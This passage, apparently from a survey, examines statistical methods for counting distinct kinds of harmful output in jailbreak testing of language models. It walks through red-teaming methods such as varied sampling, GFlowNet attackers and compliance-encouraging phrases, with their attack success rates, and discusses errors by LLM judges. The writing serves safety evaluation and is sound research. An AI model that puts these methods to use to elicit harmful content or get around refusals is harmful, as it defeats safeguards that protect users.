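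Researchers have recently applied the estimators to language models, mostly outside the study of harmful outputs. McCabe and colleagues estimated how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have, as a sign of the model's uncertainty. They sampled ten answers per question and used results from 100 answers as the reference. Entropy calculated from the ten answers was too low on average, and correcting for unseen meanings brought it closer to the reference. One of the estimators they tested divides the number of kinds observed by the Good–Turing estimate of the share already seen. For the twenty emails, this is 5/0.9 = 5.6. The calculation assumes that unseen kinds are as common as the average observed kind, which is rarely true, and it is undefined when every kind appears only once.

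*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing to estimate how many theorems and other facts a model knows but has not produced. It extrapolates from about 100,000 queries to 100 times as many, far more than the ecologists' rule of thumb allows. The analyst chooses a setting that limits how large the estimate can become.

Li and colleagues' work is the closest to safety testing. They used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model and clustering software had sorted the failures into 538 categories. They then calculated how many sessions a developer would have to test to be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of future sessions would contain an unseen category of failure. The average was 3,045. A 10% estimate from twenty responses is far weaker evidence than such a guarantee. Li and colleagues also point out that their bound doesn't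 account for how severe a failure is, so testing could still miss a very rare but catastrophic kind.

### When the estimates fail

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that each response is drawn at random from the same probability distribution. Common ways of testing for jailbreaks violate this assumption.

A tester who stops at the first success has only one harmful response per request. For any model, the Good–Turing estimate is then a 100% chance that the next harmful response will be of a new kind, while the Chao1 estimate is that only one kind exists. These two estimates contradict each other.

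If a tester checks the Good–Turing estimate after every response and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, the result can be misleading, because the estimate will eventually fall that low by chance. Li and colleagues note that the usual error bounds for Good–Turing hold only for a sample size chosen in advance. Their method gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever the tester stops.

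Samples selected for variety give the most misleading results. Hajra and colleagues begin with 1,024 partial responses, repeatedly discard those that are poor or too similar to others, and complete only the last 16 or 64. This is a sensible way to find varied failures with little compute, but it removes the repeats that the estimators depend on. If a perfect version of this method reduced the twenty emails to one of each kind, the sample would contain five classes, each seen once. The Good–Turing estimate would rise from 10% to 100% and Chao1 from 7 to 15, even though the model and its range of outputs had not changed.

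An attack that adapts to its successes changes the probabilities, which biases the estimates. Böhme found that this bias shrank over a long fuzzing campaign, because discoveries became rarer and the fuzzer had less to adapt to. A short jailbreak search that keeps rewriting its last successful prompt may end before the bias shrinks. Even without adaptation, the estimates apply only to the prompts and settings that produced the sample. Gibberish that a judge mistakes for a harmful answer raises both estimates, because each piece usually forms its own class.

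### Comparing models at the same sample size

Damianakis and Psounis compared attack systems on random samples with equal numbers of successes, so that a system with more successes would not seem more varied for that reason alone. Ecologists call this method rarefaction, and they can calculate the expected result without drawing the samples. If class i has nᵢ of the n responses, the expected number of classes among m of them is

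Σᵢ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) / C(n, m)]

As before, C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m responses from n. Each term is the chance that the smaller sample includes at least one member of that class. The formula for an ASR at a smaller budget has the same form, with successes in place of class members.

A random ten of the twenty emails would contain 3.7 kinds on average, and a random five would contain 2.7. Suppose a second model has given only five harmful responses, which fall into four kinds. The first model seems slightly more varied by raw count, with five kinds to the second model's four. At five responses each, the second model seems more varied, with four kinds to the first model's average of 2.7.

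The right comparison depends on the question. Rarefying to the same number of harmful responses shows how varied each model's failures are. Someone who wants to know what an attacker could get from 1,000 attempts should compare the models at 1,000 attempts each. If the testers collected the emails that way, they can compare the raw counts of 5 and 4 directly. Counts at equal attempts depend on both how often a model fails and how varied its failures are, so testers who report them should also report the failure rate per attempt.

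Rarefaction can't make up for a sample that is too small. In the earlier invented example, Model A gave only one harmful response to each request it failed on. Reducing Model B's sample to one harmful response per request leaves exactly one kind for each request, as it would for any model.

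## What have experiments that looked at the variety of harmful outputs found?

Researchers usually don't analyse the text of a harmful response after a judge has counted it, but two studies from 2026 did. In March, Hajra and colleagues measured how much a model's harmful responses to the same request differ from one another. In August, Ma and colleagues published HarmProfile, a collection of 80,539 harmful texts from 23 models, and compared the range of texts each model produced within broad categories of harm.

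### Sampling for variety

Repeated sampling mostly generates refusals. If a model refuses 99% of the time, 1,024 responses to a request include about ten harmful ones and more than a thousand refusals, most of which resemble one another. Hajra and colleagues' method, called varied sampling here, completes fewer of these near-copies. It relies on harmful responses differing in meaning from refusals, and on the opening of a response usually showing what the rest will be like.

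As mentioned earlier, the software starts 1,024 responses, repeatedly thins them out and completes only the last 16 or 64. Each time, it looks for the subset of openings that maximizes

average quality + λ · average distance between pairs

where λ sets how much variety matters relative to quality. Quality is the typical probability that the model gave to each token, so incoherent openings score badly. Distance is the angle between two openings' embeddings, which the software takes from the tested model's own internal activity. Checking every possible subset would take too long, so the software adds one opening at a time, always choosing the one that contributes most. This shortcut reaches at least half of the best possible total.

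The software selects openings without a judge, so it has no information about which ones will turn out harmful. Hajra and colleagues left the judge out deliberately, because it would steer the search away from any kind of harm it failed to detect.

Hajra and colleagues tested four open models: the 7B and 13B versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They gave each model 100 requests from each of the benchmarks HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and scored the responses with a HarmBench classifier. For comparison, they also used plain repeated sampling and diverse beam search, an older method that builds several responses in parallel and penalizes words they share.

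| Method | Average ASR, 16 responses | Average ASR, 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Varied sampling | 83% | 96% |
| Plain sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% |

Completing all 1,024 plain responses also gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 96%. On the two models that were timed, varied sampling with 64 responses took 8% to 29% as long.

The table compares equal numbers of completed responses, which favours varied sampling because that method also selected from 1,024 openings. On Llama 2 13B, varied sampling took about twice as long as generating 64 plain responses. Plain sampling could produce roughly 130 responses on that model in the same time, so a comparison at equal time would probably show a smaller gap.

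Diverse beam search had a different problem. On AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, only about 22 of its 64 responses contained any text. Strengthening the penalty for repeated words, which should have increased variety, cut that number to about 11 and lowered the ASR from 22% to 14%. At least for this model, the comparison is stronger evidence that diverse beam search worked poorly than that choosing responses by meaning helps.

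The percentages may not carry over to other tests. When Hajra and colleagues drew 64 plain responses per request, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 75% to 95% of requests, depending on the benchmark. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per request from the same model, it failed on only 63.9%. Angell and colleagues used different requests and a different judge. They also left the requests unaltered, whereas Hajra and colleagues added the same random text to every request to make the responses more varied. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Hajra and colleagues used the same added text and judge for all three sampling methods, so their ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages.

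A larger model, Qwen3-32B, was harder to jailbreak. On AdvBench, plain sampling gave an ASR of 15% with 64 responses and 56% with 1,024, while varied sampling gave 43% with 64. When Hajra and colleagues added to each request a short phrase encouraging compliance, the ASR rose to 99% with plain sampling and 100% with varied sampling. With both rates so high, the ASR can no longer distinguish the two methods, and a tester would have to compare the responses themselves.

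### How varied were the harmful responses?

Hajra and colleagues first counted how many harmful responses each method produced per request, including only requests where it produced at least one. Varied sampling produced more than plain sampling for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. It also produced more than diverse beam search on both Llama models, but diverse beam search produced more on some benchmarks with the Qwen models.

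A method can produce more harmful responses without producing more kinds of them. In the published examples from Qwen2.5-7B, the beam search responses to a request about identity theft are outlines with nearly the same steps, while the responses from varied sampling describe several different schemes.

Hajra and colleagues applied nine measures of variety to every request with at least two harmful responses. Seven depend on wording: distinct-n for single words and pairs, self-BLEU for sequences of one to four words, and the entropy of single words. The other two use embeddings to compare meaning. These are some of the results for AdvBench with 64 responses per request. A lower self-BLEU means less shared wording, and higher values of the other two measures shown here mean more variety.

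| Model | Method | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU, four words | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Varied sampling | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Diverse beam search | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 7B | Varied sampling | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | Plain sampling | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | Diverse beam search | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

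On Qwen2.5-7B, varied sampling did best on all nine measures and all four benchmarks. It scored better than plain sampling on both embedding measures in all sixteen combinations of model and benchmark, but worse on distinct-2 in five of them.

Hajra and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the wording measures, which capture surface differences but miss differences in meaning. Sample size may be another reason, because larger samples tend to share more wording. Varied sampling usually found more harmful responses per broken request, so its responses could score as less varied on the wording measures even if the mix of kinds were the same.

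None of the nine measures counts failure modes. An average distance of 0.47 instead of 0.31 could mean that varied sampling produced more kinds of harmful response, or more extreme versions of the same kinds. Nonsensical responses also raise the distance, and at least one of the published examples from varied sampling is close to nonsense. Hajra and colleagues conclude that their method uncovers "a broader range of failure modes". This is plausible, but to establish it they would have to sort the responses into classes and count them.

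Each method's average also includes only the requests that it broke, so the averages cover different requests. Suppose two methods both find 20 harmful responses to an easy request, and only one of them also finds two responses to a hard request. That method has found more in total, but its average is 11 per broken request and the other's is 20. Varied sampling broke the most requests, so this effect works against it on the number of harmful responses, and its lead over plain sampling there is probably real. The effect could raise or lower its average for variety. Comparing the methods only on requests that all of them broke would remove the problem.

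Another problem is that the selection rule favours responses that are far apart in embedding space, and one of the nine measures is the average distance in embedding space. The rule and the measure use different embedding models, so a high score isn't automatic, but texts that are close together in one model tend to be roughly close in another. The wording measures are more independent of the selection rule, so the results on Qwen2.5-7B are the best evidence that the method finds more varied harmful responses.

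Favouring distance between responses can also raise the ASR without adding kinds of harm. As the previous section showed, two tight clumps far apart have a high average distance, and one clump could be refusals and the other near-identical harmful answers. Hajra and colleagues plotted 1,024 responses from Llama 2 13B to each of three requests, and the harmful ones mostly formed compact clusters away from the refusals. Such plots distort distances, but the pattern would help explain why the method is so good at finding *some* harmful response. The pattern is weaker evidence that the method finds many kinds.

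### Does training on varied failures help?

Developers can train a model on harmful responses it should avoid, and a varied set might teach it to avoid more kinds of failure. Hajra and colleagues tested this by collecting harmful responses with each of their three sampling methods. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a model on each collection, with the harmful responses as examples to avoid and refusals as examples to prefer. They tested each copy by generating 64 plain responses to each request.

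| Source of the harmful examples | ASR after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 75% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Plain sampling | 36% |
| Varied sampling | 24% |

The abstract describes this result as "33% and 41% greater reductions in ASR" than with plain sampling and beam search. Those percentages compare the final rates, since varied sampling's 24% is 33% lower than plain sampling's 36% and 41% lower than beam search's 41%. The rate fell from the original 75% by 51 percentage points with varied sampling, 39 with plain sampling and 34 with beam search, so varied sampling's reduction was 31% greater than plain sampling's and 50% greater than beam search's.

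The improvement may not come from variety. In the main experiments, varied sampling got harmful responses to more requests than the other methods did, and usually more responses to each, so its training set was probably larger and covered more requests. Hajra and colleagues don't say whether they equalized the training sets, which model and requests they used, or whether they tested on the same requests they had used for training. A fairer test would compare training on two equally large sets of harmful responses to the same requests, one varied and one repetitive.

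They report one result for each method, with no margin of error. If the test used 100 requests, as the main experiments did for each benchmark, the difference between 36% and 24% is of borderline statistical significance. They also don't report whether the trained models still answered harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero.

Other studies have tested training on varied attack prompts, which is related to training on varied responses to one request but not the same. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) compared sets of attack prompts that were equal in size.

 

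Yun and colleagues trained one language model to write attack prompts against another. At intervals, they taught the target to refuse the prompts found so far and restarted the attacker so that it had to look for new weaknesses. They then took 1,024 prompts from this attacker and from each of several competing ones, trained copies of four small open models to refuse one attacker's prompts each, and tested every copy against prompts from all the attackers.

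The untrained models withstood 39.6% of the attacks on average. After training on prompts from an attacker with a simple reward for novelty, they withstood 82.9%. They withstood 91.0% after training on prompts from a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that trains the attacker to produce many different successful prompts instead of repeating the best one. Adding Yun and colleagues' restarts to the GFlowNet raised this to 99.7%. Yun and colleagues also took the prompts their method found against a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained nine larger models on them. Those models then withstood between 97% and 99% of attacks, compared with between 56% and nearly 100% when trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts.

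The sets were the same size, so the winning set did not do better by having more prompts, but it differed from the others in more than variety. Its later prompts had succeeded against a target that already refused the earlier ones, so they were probably also harder to refuse. The test attacks came from the same generators as the training prompts, so the results are weaker evidence about resistance to a wholly new kind of attack.

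To count distinct attacks, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, took 1,024 prompts from each of several attackers, grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity, and counted the groups. They also trained copies of the target model to refuse each attacker's prompts, then attacked the copies with prompts from their own method, Stable-GFlowNet.

| Attacker | Prompts that worked | Distinct attacks | Stable-GFlowNet prompts that worked after training on this attacker's prompts |
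|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 92% | 3 | Not tested |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 | 23% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 | 83% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 | 56% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 | 0.75% |

PPO and Stable-GFlowNet had almost the same per-attempt success rate, but PPO found three distinct attacks and Stable-GFlowNet found 134. The exact counts depend on how similar two prompts must be to count as the same attack, but that threshold alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Both methods generate the request itself as well as its wording, so the more varied prompts probably also drew more varied harmful responses, although Kwon and colleagues didn't measure how varied the responses were.

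Training on the most varied set gave the best protection, but in the other rows more variety didn't always mean better protection. Training on the GFlowNet's 18 distinct attacks protected the target from Stable-GFlowNet much better than training on Jailbreak-R1's 75 did, probably because the two GFlowNet methods produce similar prompts. A training set seems to help most when it resembles the later attacks, and a varied set is more likely to, though it may not.

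In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that models are vulnerable to simple changes, such as putting a request in the past tense, because their training data covers too little of what users might write. Training on a broad range of generated prompts and responses made their models considerably more robust than earlier methods did. They also used a technique that perturbs the model's internal representation of the text, so the gain does not show how much variety contributes by itself.

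Attackers can also lose variety as they improve. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker came to frame its requests in only a few ways, and the defender did poorly against unfamiliar jailbreaks. The narrow range of attacks may explain the defender's weakness, but the study didn't test this.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing in three runs with other models. By the end, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to about 62% of its original value, while the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, variety rose by 41% and 66% before it fell. The runs show that an attacker's success rate can rise while its range of attacks shrinks, but Tava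 didn't test whether the narrowing left the defender weaker.

### Harmful texts from 23 models

HarmProfile covers a much wider range of models and subjects. Ma and colleagues divided harmful content into 15 categories and 57 subcategories, such as phishing and medical misinformation. They gave models automated tasks that required examples of harmful text and were presented as tests of safety classifiers. They supplied no harmful examples, so each model had to invent both a user's request and a harmful response to it. All 23 models worked on one subcategory from each category, and nine worked on all 57.

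This design measures a different kind of variety from Hajra and colleagues' experiment. Two texts in HarmProfile can differ because they answer different requests, so a high score shows that a model covers many subjects within a category, but not how many different harmful answers it can give to any one request.

Ma and colleagues scored the texts for harmfulness and diversity. The harmfulness score is the average of two figures:

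harmfulness = 0.5 × StrongREJECT score + 0.5 × win rate

The win rate comes from GPT-4o-mini, which compared ten texts per category with texts from three other models and chose the more harmful of each pair. The diversity score, described in the previous section, combines shared wording, nearest-neighbour distance and topic coverage. The two figures correlate at only 0.41, so they partly measure different things.

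All 23 models produced harmful text in all 15 categories, so a test that recorded only whether a model had failed in each category would have given them all the same result. But their overall harmfulness scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, and most of their diversity scores lay between 0.50 and 0.72. The models were also weak in different categories. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for harmfulness on jailbreak assistance and 0.35 on copyright, while GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanizing text.

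This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that real models with the same pass-or-fail result differ in the range of their harmful outputs. But it is not a comparison of models with equal ASRs on a standard benchmark, because the models wrote their own requests.

A model can score high on one part of the diversity score and much lower on another. Among the nine models that worked on all 57 subcategories, GPT-5.4 Nano had the second-highest variety of wording, at 0.80, just behind MiniMax-M2.7. But its texts covered only 40% of the topics that the clustering software found, compared with 73% for MiniMax. GPT-5.4 Nano's texts therefore seem to express a fairly narrow set of ideas in many different ways. A tester who measured only shared wording would have rated the two models as almost equally varied.

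### Are more capable models more varied?

Ma and colleagues compared each model's diversity and harmfulness scores with its rating on LMArena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Diversity had a correlation of 0.55 with the rating (p = 0.018). Harmfulness had a correlation of 0.35, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.149). The researchers suggest that safety training may partly reduce the severity of harmful content but do less to narrow its range.

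There are too few data to support that contrast. The p-values imply that only about 18 of the 23 models had ratings. At that sample size, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations run from about 0.11 to 0.81 for diversity and from −0.14 to 0.70 for harmfulness. These intervals overlap so much that the true correlations could easily be equal.

Results within one family of models are consistent with the correlation for diversity. Among five Qwen 3.5 models, the diversity score rose from 0.38 for the smallest (4 billion parameters) to 0.60 for the largest (122 billion), although the 35-billion model scored lower than the 27-billion model (0.50 versus 0.55).

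A more basic problem is that the procedure required variety. Each model kept a log of what it had covered and had instructions to explore new scenarios and make them more severe each round. The software rejected any text whose category label the model had already used. When a new text was too similar to earlier ones, a second program prompted the model to change the subject. More capable models are generally better at following such instructions, which could produce the correlation even if their ordinary failures were no more varied than those of less capable models.

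HarmProfile therefore measures what models *can* produce when pushed to vary their output. It doesn't show how often users would see any of these texts, or how varied a model's harmful responses would be without that pressure. The results also don't cover the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because HarmProfile includes only small or openly available models from the first two and none from Anthropic.

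### When a search stops finding new kinds

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model eventually runs out of new topics if the search is long enough. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write more than 5,000 texts in a single subcategory, hate based on protected characteristics such as religion. New topics appeared quickly at first, but after about 3,000 texts the model mostly recombined old ones. Grok-4.1-Fast and GLM-5.1 showed the same pattern.

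To test whether DeepSeek had run out of topics or the procedure had stopped finding them, Ma and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for 100 topics that DeepSeek had not covered, then gave those topics to DeepSeek. DeepSeek produced a valid harmful text for every one.

The plateau therefore reflected the limits of the search, and the model's range included at least 100 more topics. Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates have the same limitation because they apply only to the search method that produced the sample.

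## How do grading errors and unequal tests distort the numbers?

Counting harmful responses, or kinds of them, requires a judge, which can mistake a harmless response for a harmful one (a false positive) or a harmful response for a harmless one (a false negative). In a test with many attempts, false positives usually distort the count more.

### How false positives add up

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to a request, but the judge wrongly flags a share f of its harmless responses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, this is

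1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

A tester who tried 100 such requests would report an ASR of about 63% even if the model had refused every time. The formula is the same as for real failures, with the judge's error rate in place of the query risk. A tester therefore can't tell from a rising ASR alone whether the model has a small risk or the judge has a small error rate.

False positives raise the per-attempt rate much less, because a false positive rate of 0.1% adds at most 0.1 percentage points to it. If the ASR is 63% and the per-attempt rate is 0.1%, the judge's errors alone could explain the result. False negatives hardly affect an ASR based on many attempts. A judge that misses one harmful response in five will still almost certainly catch at least one out of ten such responses.

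Real errors tend to cluster on certain requests, which limits how much they inflate the ASR. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses to one request in ten and none to the others, its average error rate is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 attempts per request, the false ASR would be 10%, compared with 63% if the errors were spread evenly.

Judges' measured error rates are much higher than 0.1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tested six judges, and the best one wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless responses in one human-labelled set and 3.9% in another. At 3.9%, a judge would have an 86% chance of counting at least one of 50 independent harmless responses as a success. But these sets contain responses to jailbreaks, and the second excludes refusals, so the error rate on plain refusals is probably much lower. A judge's overall accuracy can also mislead. On the second set,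 JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, yet more than a third of the responses it flagged were harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models with five methods, including best-of-N sampling with up to 10,000 attempts per request. People then labelled 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged and found 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts agree with its report that higher harm ratings were rarer.) Angell and colleagues also used a StrongREJECT classifier for their 10,000-response experiment, but with a stricter threshold, so the 22% doesn't apply directly to their results. It is still a reason for caution about their figure of 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

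The four other judges that the study's title refers to agreed with the human labels on little more than half of a balanced sample of these responses. One judge had already wrongly marked every harmless response in that sample as harmful, so the sample consists of hard cases. The four judges could still be around 90% accurate on more ordinary collections.

### Why a count of distinct outputs can suffer more

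Suppose a model gives five harmful responses to a phishing request: three fake bank alerts and two fake delivery notices. The judge also flags as harmful five pieces of gibberish that mention accounts and passwords. Each piece is different, so each forms its own class. The tester now has ten supposedly harmful responses in seven classes, with sizes 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

| | Correct verdicts | With five false positives |
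|---|---|---|
| Request counts as broken in the ASR | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful responses | 5 | 10 |
| Distinct harmful outputs | 2 | 7 |
| Good–Turing chance that the next harmful response is a new kind | 0% | 50% |
| Chao1 estimate of the total number of kinds | 2 | 19.5 |

The errors leave the ASR unchanged and double the number of harmful responses, but they multiply the number of kinds by 3.5 and the Chao1 estimate by almost ten. Chao1 increases most because it squares the number of kinds seen once, giving 7 + 5²/(2 × 1) = 19.5. The version that Spangher and colleagues use gives 12, which is still six times the correct figure.

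Repetitive errors distort the numbers less. If the judge had flagged five copies of the same polite refusal, they would have formed one class of five. The tester would have counted three kinds, the Good–Turing estimate would have stayed at 0%, and Chao1 would have given 3.

False positives can keep adding to a count of distinct outputs as attempts increase, but their effect on the ASR is capped because each request can be counted as broken only once. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of responses and no two of the errors are alike, a model that always refuses would appear to produce about one distinct harmful output in 1,000 attempts, ten in 10,000 and 100 in 100,000.

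Biologists have the same problem when they count microbes by their DNA, because a misread sequence can look like a new species. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, simulated communities of 2,000 species in which each specimen had a 10% chance of being mistaken for a new species. The number of species seen exactly once kept rising as the sample grew, whereas without errors it eventually fell. Testers could plot the number of kinds of harmful output seen exactly once. A continued rise would be a reason to check the judge, but it wouldn't prove error, because a model with very many rare kinds of output would show the same pattern for a long time.

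False negatives lower the count. If a judge misses 20% of harmful responses at random, it has a 20% chance of missing a kind that appears once in the sample, but a less than 1% chance of missing a kind that appears three times. A judge that fails to recognize a particular style is a bigger problem. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of harmful responses could raise the share that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If a judge always missed harmful instructions written as a story, the tester would never count that kind, however large the sample.

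### One set of attacks, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests and three ways of judging success. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. The third judge, Qwen3-30B, applies StrongREJECT's written instructions, which require a successful response to be reasonably specific and convincing.

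| Test | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional-scenario attack, three models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| 100 responses to each unaltered request, Llama 2 only | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack translates each request into four less widely spoken languages and translates the responses back. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last when Qwen3-30B graded the responses. Nguyen and colleagues read one Vicuna response to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't answer the request.

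Qwen3-30B wasn't the strictest judge for every attack. It counted 56 successes in 150 cases for the fictional-scenario attack, while the trained classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these responses, so they could not calculate any judge's error rate.

In the third test, Nguyen and colleagues used no jailbreak and sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times at temperature 0.8. Keyword matching had flagged none of the single responses to these requests in the main experiment, but over 100 responses it counted every request as broken. If keyword matching wrongly flagged just 5% of responses, that alone would produce almost exactly this result. Some of the responses were incoherent but contained words from the request.

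Nguyen and colleagues read the responses and estimated that the model had really answered about 42% of the requests at least once. They call this an informal observation because they judged success without fixed criteria. Still, 42% is far above the zero that all three judges gave for single responses, so repeated sampling probably did expose real failures.

Of the two types of false positive in these experiments, incoherent responses could inflate a count of distinct outputs more, because each one could add a new kind. Repeated translations of one request are nearly identical, so they would add about one kind to that request's total.

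### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two ASRs makes sense under two conditions. The quantities that the ASRs estimate must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must estimate its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would lack conceptual coherence, and adding patients would not fix this.

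They found a similar mismatch in the earlier study of decoding settings. That study reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival attack. But its method had 392 attempts per request and the rival had one, so the difference doesn't show which method is more effective per attempt.

Unequal budgets can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64%, and the fictional-scenario attack had 32%. The rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request, and the fictional-scenario attack only one. When both could draw at most five, the rewriting attack's ASR fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

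Grading errors can make measurements invalid even when the budgets match. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, it catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones.

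Real judges also seem to treat models differently. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two popular judges on 5.27 million responses. The two judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, even though all four models in the second comparison were derived from the same Mistral model.

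Both conditions also apply to counts of distinct outputs, where they are more demanding. Conceptual coherence requires the same requests, attack routes, stopping rule and rule for when two outputs count as the same. It also requires either equal attempts or equal numbers of harmful responses, depending on the question. Measurement validity requires the judge and the software that sorts responses into kinds to work about equally well on both models. Suppose two models each have two real kinds of harmful output, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of one model's harmless responses and 0.5% of the other's. If every false positive looked new, the counts after 1,000 attempts would be about three and seven, and the judge's errors alone would make the second model seem more than twice as varied.

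The choice of requests can also distort the count. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found some that few people would object to, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model need not refuse an acceptable request, so it may give many different answers. A few such requests could therefore make up most of the distinct outputs counted as harmful.

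### Checking the judge

The most direct remedy is for people to read every response that the judge flags, as Hughes and colleagues did for best-of-N sampling. In a test with a million harmless responses, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would leave only about 1,000 false positives to read. A tester who needs only the number of kinds can start with one response from each class, which means reading seven responses instead of ten in the phishing example. The tester also needs to read a sample of the unflagged responses to check for harmful ones that the judge missed.

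Human labels aren't perfectly reliable either, and producing them exposes reviewers to unpleasant material. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine people labelled the same 40 responses. Their agreement score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.63 for whether the response gave practical help and 0.54 for whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable. One person labelled the remaining 819 responses.

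Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand whenever researchers introduce a new attack or defence. This can reveal a badly broken judge, but it isn't enough for repeated sampling. If the judge makes no mistakes on 100 harmless responses, its error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, nearly every request would produce at least one false success if attempted 1,000 times. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless responses without an error.

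Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, because picking the highest-scoring of many responses also picks out the judge's mistakes. Testers could run the procedure on a large set of known refusals and see how many requests it wrongly reports as broken. For a count of distinct outputs, they could mix refusals and gibberish with a known number of kinds of harmful response, then check whether the procedure reports that number. Preparing realistic test material would take considerable work, and the results might not hold for a new model or attack.

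### Correcting for known errors

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct the per-attempt rate without reading every response. Let s be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then

corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of all responses, and that it flags 90% of harmful responses (s) and 5% of harmless ones (f). The corrected rate of harmful responses is then (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this kind of correction and adds confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the test and the human-labelled sample used to estimate the error rates.

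The correction can produce an impossible result, as it does for the MLCommons benchmark. On the benchmark's human-labelled responses, the judge flagged 83.6% of the harmful ones and 37.9% of the harmless ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. The formula then gives a harmful share of (0.1865 − 0.379)/(0.836 − 0.379), or about −42%. The judge's error rates evidently differed between the labelled sample and the benchmark, perhaps because the sample contained more difficult responses.

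*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones, because s − f is then close to zero. It also warns against using one set of error rates for several models without checking that they apply to each. Measuring error rates separately for every model multiplies the amount of human labelling needed.

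*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N sampling from the highest ASR among the attacks to the lowest. The correction suits a search that stops at its first flagged response. At 22% precision, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of having produced harmful output, but a request with ten has a 92% chance if the judge's errors are independent. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. This helps less when errors cluster, because all ten flags could result from the same mistake.

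Neither correction fixes a count of distinct outputs. In the phishing example, a tester who knew that five of the ten responses were wrongly flagged would still not know which five, so the remaining five could belong to anywhere from two to five kinds.

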